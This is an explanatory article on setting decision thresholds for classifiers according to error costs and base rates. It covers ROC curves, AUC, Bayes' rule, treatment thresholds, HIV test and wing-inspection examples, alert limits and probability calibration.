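# Setting decision thresholds for AI outputs according to stakes and base rates

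## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A decision threshold is the score at or above which a system treats a case as positive. Spam filters, fraud detectors, face recognition software and programs that read medical scans all give each case a *score*, a number that is higher when the case looks more like what the system is meant to detect, such as a junk message or a tumour. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a low one produces many false alarms while a high one misses real cases. The best choice depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common real cases are, so a threshold that works well in one place can work badly in another, even with the same software.

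Eye pressure is a simple example of a score because it is a single physical reading. Glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, usually comes with high eye pressure, but some healthy eyes have high pressure too. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a hypothetical population in which readings below 10 always mean health, readings above 40 always mean disease, and readings in between occur in both groups. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 10 or above finds practically every case but also frightens many healthy people with a false diagnosis. With a threshold of 35, hardly any healthy people get a false diagnosis, but more than half of the people with glaucoma go untreated. With a threshold of 20, the doctor catches 90% of the diseased eyes and wrongly flags 50% of the healthy ones.

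No threshold avoids both errors, because the readings of healthy and diseased eyes overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more healthy eyes. Only better evidence, such as a second test, can reduce one error without adding to the other.

### Counting the errors

The table below shows what a system might do with 10,000 cases. Its counts are ten times those in a worked example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026).

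| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Non-cases | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

Reading across the rows gives two rates. The *true positive rate* is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Doctors call it sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that the system wrongly flags, here 900 of 9,000, or 10%. Together, these rates are the system's *operating point* at this threshold. The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are real, which is also 10% in this table.

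The person who receives the alerts needs to know what share of them are correct, which can be calculated from the first column. Of 1,700 alerts, 800 are correct, so the *positive predictive value*, or precision, is 47%. People often confuse precision with the rates above. A false positive rate of 10% sounds as if one alert in ten is wrong, but in this table more than half are.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the positive predictive value (PPV) directly. Write π for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

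$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are real and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are flagged by mistake. The rule is easier to use with odds. An alert is eight times as likely for a real case as for a non-case (80% divided by 10%), a number called the *likelihood ratio* of an alert. Before the alert, the odds that a case is real are 1 to 9. Multiplying by eight gives odds of 8 to 9, or 8 chances in 17, which is the 47% from the table.

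Now keep the system and its threshold exactly as they are and change only the base rate.

| Base rate | Real cases in 10,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 88.9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

A developer who tests the system on a collection where half the cases are real can truthfully report that 89% of its alerts were correct. For a customer with one real case in a thousand, only about one alert in 126 will be correct, because the same system has far more non-cases to flag by mistake. This calculation assumes that the true positive and false positive rates stay the same when the base rate changes, which holds if only the mix of real cases and non-cases changes. If the real cases in the new setting are also milder or better hidden, the true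 positive rate will fall as well.

The base rate also affects how many extra false alarms come with each extra case caught when a threshold is made more lenient. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a breast cancer example in which a stricter threshold catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, while a more lenient one catches 95% and wrongly flags 50%. The two percentages apply to groups that can differ greatly in size. Among 10,000 women of whom 100 have cancer, the lenient threshold catches 15 more cancers and wrongly flags 2,970 more healthy women, or 198 for each additional cancer. If half the women had cancer, it would catch 750 more cancers and wrongly flag 1,500 more healthy women, or two for each additional cancer.

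### Building an ROC curve

An *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve) plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes drawing it by sweeping the threshold across the scores and recording both rates at each setting. In an example with ten cases, five of them actual positives, the threshold starts above the highest score, where the system flags nothing, and then moves down past one case at a time.

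| Threshold | Case newly flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | real | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | real | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | non-case | 40% | 20% |
| 0.70 | real | 60% | 20% |
| 0.60 | real | 80% | 20% |
| 0.55 | non-case | 80% | 40% |
| 0.40 | non-case | 80% | 60% |
| 0.30 | real | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | non-case | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | non-case | 100% | 100% |

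On a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, lowering the threshold past each of the five real cases moves the line up by a fifth, and lowering it past each of the five non-cases moves the line right by a fifth. A perfect system's line would go straight up to the top left corner and then across. Random scores would produce a line that roughly follows the diagonal.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The ten cases make 25 such pairs, and the real case scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

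The area cannot help a user choose a threshold, because it is 0.80 in every row of the table. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.30 reduces missed cases from three in five to none, but raises false alarms from none to three in five non-cases. The area also does not reflect the base rate. In a worked comparison in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), it stayed at 0.934 when the base rate dropped from 50% to 5%, while average precision, which summarises the positive predictive value across thresholds, fell from 0.918 to 0.463.

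The area under the ROC curve can mislead even when it is used only to pick the better of two systems. Two curves may cross, so that one system is better at strict thresholds and the other at lenient ones. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites an earlier comparison of classifiers on ten datasets in which a single method was best along the whole curve on only one of them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical team that sees a million cases a month, of which one in a hundred is real. A false alarm costs the team $10 and a miss costs $100. When the team could follow up only 5,000 alerts, the model with the larger area (0.7695 against 0.7471) caught 562 real cases and the other caught 603, so using the model with the smaller area would save about $4,500.

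Hand's deeper objection is that, if users always set the best threshold for their costs, the area is an average loss over many possible cost ratios, with weights that depend on the model's own scores. Comparing two models by area then means using different weights for each. This objection depends on the assumption about how users set thresholds. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly drawn case, the area tracks expected loss with the same cost weights for every model. Under either assumption, the area averages over many thresholds, but a working system needs a single threshold.

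*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) is harsher, stating that its author knows of no use of the ROC curve that coherently informs clinical decisions. That seems too strong, because the curve shows every available operating point, each corresponding to a threshold. Choosing among them also requires a base rate and a set of costs.

### Telling cases apart and placing the threshold

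A system's threshold is separate from its ability to distinguish real cases from non-cases. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". Swets and colleagues describe two ways to improve a diagnosis. One is to gather better evidence, so that the two groups overlap less. The other is to put the threshold in a better place for the situation, which can be as simple as changing a setting.

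A single accuracy figure mixes the two up. Suppose three listeners try to detect a faint tone, which is present on half the trials. The first is cautious, reports 50% of the tones and gives false alarms on 2% of the silent trials. The second reports 84% with 16% false alarms, and the third, who says yes very readily, reports 98% with 50%. Counting correct answers puts the second listener first with 84%, and the other two behind with 74% each. Yet all three may hear equally well. If the strength of sensation follows a bell curve on both kinds of trial, with the same spread, the distance between the two curves is

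$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For each listener *d′* comes to about 2. They differ only in how much sensation they require before saying yes. When the spreads are unequal, *d′* is no longer constant along the curve, which is one reason why applied work generally prefers the area.

Engineers first used ROC curves in the Second World War to judge how well radar equipment told enemy planes from random interference. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) described the general problem of an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where, according to the magazine Acoustics Today (2021), their colleague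 Spike Tanner applied the mathematics to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli give rise to sensations. David Green and John Swets extended Tanner's ideas into a general theory of detection, and their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* became the standard account of it. The theory let psychologists separate how well a person hears a signal from how willing that person is to say "yes".

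### Why 0.5 is not a neutral default

Many programs come with a default threshold. In scikit-learn, a widely used open-source library for machine learning, a two-way classifier that outputs probabilities predicts the positive class when its probability is above 0.5. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, the library's guide, warns that such cut-offs are "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". It compares the prediction to the chance of rain and the decision to whether to take an umbrella. People who agree on a 30% chance of rain can sensibly disagree about whether to take one.

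A default threshold of 0.5, which flags whatever is more likely real than not, assumes that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If a case has exactly a one-half probability of being real, flagging it and ignoring it are equally likely to be mistakes, so a person should be indifferent between them only if the two mistakes are equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank may rationally refuse even though it is most likely legitimate. In scikit-learn's example of an insurance company, tuning for the company's own costs and benefits moved the threshold to about 0.02 without changing the ROC curve. If the probabilities were right, 49 in 50 flagged cases with that score would be false alarms.

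All of this assumes that the score is a probability, and often it is not. Squaring every score in the list of ten cases does not change their order, so the curve and the area under it stay the same. But a threshold of 0.5 flags six of the original scores and only three of the squared ones, and the true positive rate falls from 80% to 40%.

Researchers also treat the costs as equal when they compare models by accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each. At a base rate of 1%, the system in the first table would be right 89.9% of the time, while a useless rule that never flags anything would be right 99% of the time. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that in criminal sentencing accuracy equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.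 They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them and the area under the ROC curve at the third, which specialises in health. Hand thinks that researchers choose equal costs mostly for convenience.

Even a carefully chosen threshold can become an unexamined default when people reuse it for a new purpose. Early HIV antibody tests had thresholds chosen for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. As Swets and colleagues recount, laboratories kept the same thresholds when they began testing people, for whom a false alarm means a frightening wait for a second test. The laboratories used these thresholds for low-risk blood donors, military recruits and visitors to methadone clinics, even though infection rates differed widely among these groups.

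## How error costs and base rates fix the best threshold

The best threshold gives the lowest average cost per decision. Finding it requires a cost for each of four outcomes: the system flags a real case (a true positive, or TP), misses a real case (a false negative, FN), flags a non-case (a false positive, FP) or leaves a non-case alone (a true negative, TN). The costs can be in money, years of life or any other unit, provided all four use the same one. A benefit counts as a negative cost.

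### Deriving the rule

Take one case with score *s*, and let *p* be the probability that it is real, given that score. Flagging the case has an expected cost of *p*·C(TP) + (1 − *p*)·C(FP). Ignoring it has an expected cost of *p*·C(FN) + (1 − *p*)·C(TN). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$p\,(C_{FN}-C_{TP}) > (1-p)\,(C_{FP}-C_{TN})$$

The left side is the probability that the case is real, multiplied by the loss that flagging prevents if it is. The right side is the probability that the case is not real, multiplied by the loss that flagging causes if it is not.

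By Bayes' rule, the odds that the case is real are π/(1 − π) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, L(*s*). This likelihood ratio belongs to one exact score, whereas the likelihood ratio of an alert lumps together every score above the threshold. Substituting and rearranging gives the rule, which is to flag a case when

$$L(s) > K, \qquad K = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{C_{FN}-C_{TP}}$$

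The first fraction in *K* is the odds against a case being real. If correct decisions cost nothing, the second fraction is one divided by the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The threshold is therefore higher when real cases are rare and lower when misses are costly. Swets and colleagues credit the rule to the 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox.

In the glaucoma example, an eye pressure of 30 is about twice as likely in a diseased eye as in a healthy one, and a pressure of 20 is about half as likely. If a third of a clinic's patients have glaucoma and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, *K* is 2, so the doctor should diagnose glaucoma at pressures of 30 or more. If half the patients have it and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, *K* is one half, and the threshold falls to 20.

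A single threshold is enough only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) proves that there is exactly one best threshold under this condition. The condition can fail when real cases vary more than non-cases. Suppose scores follow bell curves, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for non-cases and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 for real cases. A score of −4 is then about 17 times as likely for a real case as for a non-case, so the rule would flag very low scores as well as high ones.

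### The slope of the ROC curve

Lowering the threshold slightly adds a few real cases and a few non-cases to the alerts. The slope of the ROC curve at that point is the share of all real cases added divided by the share of all non-cases added, and it equals the likelihood ratio of the score at the threshold. The curve is steep at strict thresholds, where each step down adds a much larger share of the real cases than of the non-cases. The user should keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to *K*.

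Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, draw this as a set of parallel lines with slope *K* on the ROC graph. All operating points on one line have the same expected cost, and lines nearer the top left corner have lower expected cost. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, gives an example with 1,200 patients, 200 of them ill. Test A catches 140 of the ill and wrongly flags 100 of the healthy, while test B catches 80 and wrongly flags 40. Each test makes 160 errors, so both are 87% accurate. The line from B to A has a slope of 5 (30 percentage points up, 6 across), which equals the odds against illness in this group. The tests therefore tie if the two kinds of error are equally bad, and A is better if misses are worse. If only 1% of patients were ill, A would be better only if a miss were at least about 20 times as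 bad as a false alarm.

At a base rate of 1%, the more lenient of the two breast cancer thresholds described earlier produced 198 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. It is therefore the better choice only if missing a cancer is more than 198 times as bad as wrongly flagging a healthy woman.

A curve drawn from a few cases is a staircase with no useful slope. Provost and Fawcett therefore stretch a tight line, called the convex hull, over its outer corners. In the earlier list of ten scored cases, only three thresholds lie at corners that can ever give the lowest cost: 0.90 when *K* is above 2, 0.60 when it is between one half and 2, and 0.30 when it is below one half. A user can discard the other thresholds before knowing anything about costs.

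In *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, the National Academies work through an example of screening for a slow-growing cancer. Early detection adds half a year of life, and a false alarm subtracts 0.05 years because follow-up surgery carries risks. If 10% of the people screened have the cancer, *K* is 0.90, and the best operating point catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 17% of healthy people. If 1% have it, *K* is 9.9, and the best point catches 42% of cancers and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. The table below gives the totals for 10,000 people at a 1% base rate.

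| Policy | Cancers missed | False alarms | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Threshold chosen for a 10% base rate | 20 | 1,683 | 94 |
| Threshold chosen for a 1% base rate | 58 | 99 | 34 |

If a hospital used the first threshold on the healthier population, screening would do more harm than not screening, even though the test is just as good.

Many researchers avoid choosing costs by picking the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. At this threshold, the slope of the ROC curve is 1. It minimizes the expected cost of errors only if the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm equals the odds against a real case. Using the index at a base rate of 1% therefore amounts to treating a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm. On data from coronavirus antibody tests, de Paula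 and colleagues found that using explicit costs and base rates instead cut the estimated cost of errors by up to 63%, with the largest reduction in the most lopsided settings they tried.

### The rule for probabilities

If the system outputs a probability, the user can apply the first inequality directly. Solving it for *p* gives

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}$$

When correct decisions cost nothing, the best probability threshold is 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally costly, 10% when a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, and about 1% when it is a hundred times as costly.

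The base rate enters this formula only through *p*. An eye pressure of 30 means a 50% chance of glaucoma in a clinic where a third of patients have the disease, but only about a 2% chance in a population where one person in a hundred has it. If the costs of errors are the same in both places, a doctor can use the same probability cut-off, but it will correspond to a much higher pressure where the disease is rarer. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated for each population, so that about 10 in 100 people given a 10% probability have the disease.

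### Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the probability rule to many doctors in a 1975 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They considered a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the model, the benefit *B* is how much better off an ill patient is with treatment than without it. The harm *H* is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. Treating and not treating have equal expected value when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*H*, so the doctor should treat above a probability of

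$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

This is the same cut-off as before, with *B* in place of C(FN) − C(TP) and *H* in place of C(FP) − C(TN). A treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm is worth giving whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

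*A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) lists the model's assumptions: the patient either has one particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and ill patients both benefit from the treatment and suffer its side effects. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of ordering a test first, with a threshold on either side of that option.

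Some evidence suggests that doctors' choices follow the model. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, written cases of leukaemia and of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Fewer participants chose to treat as the harms grew relative to the benefits, even though the stated probability of embolism stayed at 50%. A model that combined calculation with anticipated regret matched their choices better than expected value alone. But the survey gave participants the correct threshold for the basic version of each case, so it is weak evidence that doctors would find the threshold unaided.

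The formula needs more care when the score predicts an event that the treatment is meant to prevent, as in many medical AI systems. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues warn that it is then easy to count the event twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. Their version of the rule divides the harm of treatment by the share of events it prevents. For example, if a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new blood clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth giving when the risk of a clot without it exceeds 0.02/0.80, or 2.5%. The general formula gives the same answer if the cost of a true positive includes both the bleeding and the clots that the drug fails to prevent.

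### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose the scores of non-cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0, those of real cases follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. This is the same separation (*d′* = 2) as for the three listeners described earlier. Dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other gives a likelihood ratio of e^(2*s* − 2), and setting that equal to *K* gives the best threshold:

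$$s^* = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln K$$

At a base rate of 1%, if a miss and a false alarm have equal costs, *K* is 99 and the best threshold is about 3.3. If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, *K* falls to 0.99 and the best threshold to about 1.0. The table shows both thresholds applied to 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real. One false alarm counts as one unit of cost.

| Threshold | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alerts correct | Total cost, errors equally bad | Total cost, misses 100 times worse |
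|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3.3 | 10 | 5 | 67% | 95 | 9,000 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 1,583 | 5% | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 |

A threshold of 3.3 catches about 10% of real cases with a false positive rate of 0.05%, and most of its alerts are correct. A threshold of 1.0 catches about 84% with a false positive rate of 16%, and 95% of its alerts are false. When a miss is 100 times worse than a false positive, errors at 1.0 still do about a third as much total harm as errors at 3.3, though a manager who saw only the share of false alerts might conclude that the system was broken. When the two errors are equally bad, even the best threshold is barely better than switching the system off.

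The share of alerts that are correct is higher than the probability that a case exactly at the threshold is real. A case that scores exactly 3.3 has a 50% chance of being real, and a case that scores exactly 1.0 has a chance of about 1%. The shares of correct alerts at those thresholds are higher, at 67% and 5%, because they include cases that score well above the threshold. A user who requires half of all alerts to be correct is therefore setting a more lenient threshold than one who requires every alert to be at least 50% likely to be correct.

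Since only *K* matters, a tenfold change in either the odds against a real case or the cost ratio moves the threshold by the same amount, 1.15 in this example. The shift is larger for a weaker system. If the two curves were 1 apart, the best threshold at equal costs would be about 5.1, and the system would catch about 2 of every 100,000 real cases. Ignoring a weak detector of something rare may therefore minimize expected error costs.

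### HIV tests and aircraft wings

Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, argued that important fields were ignoring this arithmetic, citing HIV testing and aircraft inspection as examples. Swets and colleagues later gave the data for both.

Manufacturers set the thresholds of early HIV blood tests, apparently without publishing their reasons. One widely used test caught 95% of infections and wrongly flagged 17% of uninfected samples. Another was about equally good at telling the two groups apart, but its stricter threshold caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. Moving from the stricter threshold to the more lenient one catches 3 more of every 100 infections and wrongly flags 12 more of every 100 uninfected people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is taking the test. The table uses Swets and colleagues' infection rates for four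 groups.

| Group | Infected per 100,000 | *K* if errors are equally bad | Extra false alarms per extra infection found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk blood donors | 30 | 3,300 | 13,300 |
| High-risk blood donors | 95 | 1,050 | 4,200 |
| Military recruits | 150 | 670 | 2,700 |
| Methadone clinic visitors | 45,000 | 1.2 | 5 |

If costs were constant, the best operating point would move from the bottom left corner of the ROC graph for low-risk donors to near the middle for methadone clinic visitors. But the costs also varied, since a missed infection in donated blood can infect the recipient, while a false alarm in a life insurance examination can harm a person for years. Swets and colleagues also report that a drug company declined an offer of software that would have let doctors set a suitable threshold for its test.

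Even after a second test, most positive diagnoses could be wrong. In a company's workforce with an infection rate of 0.3%, an employee who tested positive for the virus on both the screening test and the more expensive confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of being infected.

In aircraft wing inspection, the harm from a missed crack favors a lenient threshold, but the rarity of cracks favors a strict one. A missed crack can kill many passengers, while a false alarm takes a plane out of service. If one inspected part in 10,000 had a crack, a miss would have to be about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm just to bring *K* down to 1.

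In practice, the inspectors had no common threshold. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, which reveal flaws through changes in a magnetic field. The technicians' false positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. The average area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, ranged from about 0.95 at the best base to 0.55 at the worst, so better thresholds would have solved only part of the problem. Swets and colleagues found no sign in the published literature that anyone had acted on the results, but commercial weather forecasters had been using the formula since the 1970s.

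### When costs are unknown or do not add up

The derivation assumes that someone knows the costs. Often people can only guess at them or disagree about them, but a rough figure is still useful because the total cost changes slowly near the best threshold. In the bell-curve example, suppose misses are really 100 times worse than false alarms, but the user assumes they are 50 times worse. The threshold rises from 1.0 to 1.34, and the total cost rises by about 9%. If the user assumed that the two errors were equally bad, the total cost would nearly triple.

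The derivation also adds up the costs of separate errors, as if the thousandth false alarm did the same damage as the first. This assumption fails when people stop responding to alarms. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026), a review of systems that warn of life-threatening reactions to infection, describes "alarm fatigue", in which clinicians lose trust in the alerts because too many are false. A false alarm then has an extra cost, because it makes staff more likely to ignore the next real case.

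The best threshold can change when staff ignore some alerts. A threshold of 1.0 produces about 1,670 alerts, and if staff respond to only half of them, chosen at random, they help 42 of the 100 real cases. A threshold of 2.15 produces about 200 alerts, and if staff respond to all of them, they help 44 real cases and waste much less time. With misses 100 times worse than false alarms, the formula would wrongly favour the threshold of 1.0 because it assumes that staff act on every alert.

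Expected cost also ignores how widely the outcomes vary. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) compares cycling to work, which may end in heavy rain, with driving. Both choices are worth 25 points on average, but the cyclist could lose as much as 90 points and the driver 50. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome should drive. Similarly, an organization that could be ruined by one very large loss should count that loss at more than its face value. If the loss comes from a miss, the threshold should be lower.

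### When staff can handle only a fixed number of alerts

The rule applies to each case separately, but when investigators can handle only a limited number of cases, investigating one may mean leaving out another. Provost and Fawcett treat this as a problem of catching as many real cases as possible with a limited number of alerts. If every case takes the same effort and has the same costs, investigators should rank the cases by score and work down from the top until they run out of time. The threshold is then the score of the last case they can reach.

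Suppose the 10,000 cases in the bell-curve example arrive every month, a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, and the staff can investigate 500 alerts a month. Without that limit, the best threshold is 1.0. If the staff kept that threshold and worked through the alerts in order of arrival, they would reach only 30% of them and find about 25 of the 100 real cases. Raising the threshold to 1.7 reduces the alerts to 500 and finds 62 real cases. If the number of cases doubles while the staff stays the same, the threshold has to rise to about 2.05, and the share of real cases found falls to 48%. A case scoring 1.9 would then no longer be investigated, though it would have been the month before.

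The costs still set a minimum threshold. With equal costs, for example, only about 15 of the 10,000 cases are worth flagging, and the staff should leave the remaining slots empty. The costs also determine how much extra staff would be worth. At the threshold of 1.7, the next case has about a 4% chance of being real. If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $1,000, investigating that case saves about $30 on average, so the organization should hire more investigators if one more investigation costs less than that. This assumes that the $10 excludes the investigator's time.

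In real systems, the yield falls quickly as the number of alerts grows. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* (2026) tests a model that predicts which students will withdraw from a course.

| Students alerted | Share of alerts correct | Share of withdrawals caught | Share correct among the latest tenth added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 83% | 32% | 83% |
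| Top 20% | 67% | 51% | 50% |
| Top 30% | 55% | 63% | 33% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the relevant one for a college deciding whether to pay for more advisers. Extending support from the top 20% to the top 30% would add a group in which a third of students would withdraw, even though 55% of all alerts would still be correct.

A limit on alerts can also make a target true positive rate unrealistic. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths within 30 days among intensive care patients. To catch 90% of deaths, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients held back from the database used to build it, and 75 of every 100 in a separate database. When it could flag only 10 of every 100, it caught 52% of deaths in the first database and 34% in the second. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh,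 Shah and Vickers, 2023) proposes judging a model by the benefit it can deliver within such limits. By that standard, a hospital without enough staff to respond to more alerts gains little from a lower threshold, however harmful the misses are.

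## Turning scores into probabilities and adjusting for a new base rate

The costs set a cut-off, and a case is flagged if its probability of being real exceeds that cut-off. This works only if the system produces actual probabilities. Many systems do not, even when their scores run from 0 to 1 or carry a percent sign.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance

Face recognition software converts each image of a face into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score for two lists, on a scale the developer chose. In 2023, a police sergeant in Jacksonville, Florida, ran images from a restaurant's security camera through such a program. According to the investigating officer's notes, the sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The officer repeated the figure in an application for an arrest warrant, and police arrested Dillon.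 Prosecutors later dropped the charges. As Dillon's lawyers wrote in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a score of 93% does not mean a 93% probability that the suspect is the person in the picture.

Different programs give the same pair of faces very different scores. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US agency that tests such software, gives the results of four algorithms that compared photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The third column shows how often photographs of two different people score at least as high.

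| Algorithm | Score | Different-person pairs scoring as high | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | fewer than 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | fewer than 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | failed match |
| Cogent Thales, 2014 | 2521 | about 1 in 2 | failed match |

A score of 0.41 on Paravision's scale is therefore much stronger evidence than 0.56 on NEC's.

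The third column is more informative than the score, but it gives the false positive rate, not the chance that a match is wrong. If one in 1,000 different-person pairs reaches a certain score, and only one in 10,000 of the pairs compared shows the same person, a pair that reaches that score has at most a 9% chance of being a true match.

### Calibrating a score

When a calibrated system gives cases a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are real. To check calibration, an analyst sorts cases with known outcomes into bands by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of real cases. Scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* explains that different kinds of model fail this check in different ways. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each piece of evidence as independent, counts overlapping evidence more than once, so its probabilities cluster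 near 0 and 1. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and rarely gives a probability near 0 or 1, because nearly all the trees would have to agree.

A user can keep such a model and add a step that converts its scores into probabilities. This step needs cases that the developer did not use for training and whose outcomes are known. Models do better on their training cases than on new ones, so a conversion based on training cases would give probabilities that are too extreme.

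*Logistic scaling*, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{As+B}}$$

The user runs the model on the held-out cases, then uses a computer to find the values of *A* and *B* that make the known outcomes most probable. *A* sets how steep the curve is, and *B* shifts it sideways. In the earlier example of two bell curves, with a mean score of 0 for non-cases and 2 for real cases, a large sample with equal numbers of each would give *A* = −2 and *B* = 2. A score of 2 then means an 88% chance that the case is real. The formula fits this example exactly because the two bell curves have the same spread. When the spreads differ, no choice of *A* and *B* gives the right probability at every score.

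*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The usual procedure sorts the cases from lowest to highest score and assigns 1 to each real case and 0 to each non-case. Wherever a value is higher than the next, the procedure merges the two into a block and replaces both with their average. It repeats this until the values never decrease. The table shows the result for the ten cases used earlier to draw an ROC curve.

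| Scores | Outcomes, lowest score first | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20 | non-case, non-case | 0% |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 | real, non-case, non-case | 33% |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | real, real, non-case | 67% |
| 0.90, 0.95 | real, real | 100% |

The upper three blocks start at 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, the only three thresholds that can give the lowest cost for these cases. This is because the merging procedure is equivalent to drawing the convex hull of the ROC curve, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains.

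The 0% and 100% in this table are unreliable because each is based on only two cases. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, but it easily fits chance patterns in the data. According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression does at least as well as logistic scaling with more than about 1,000 cases, while logistic scaling is better suited to small samples.

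A model can be well calibrated without being informative. For example, a model that assigns every patient the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to treat.

### Correcting for a new base rate

A model calibrated on one population will usually give wrong probabilities in another where real cases are rarer. Medical researchers, for example, may recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease that affects only 1% of the public. If they know both base rates, they can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it.

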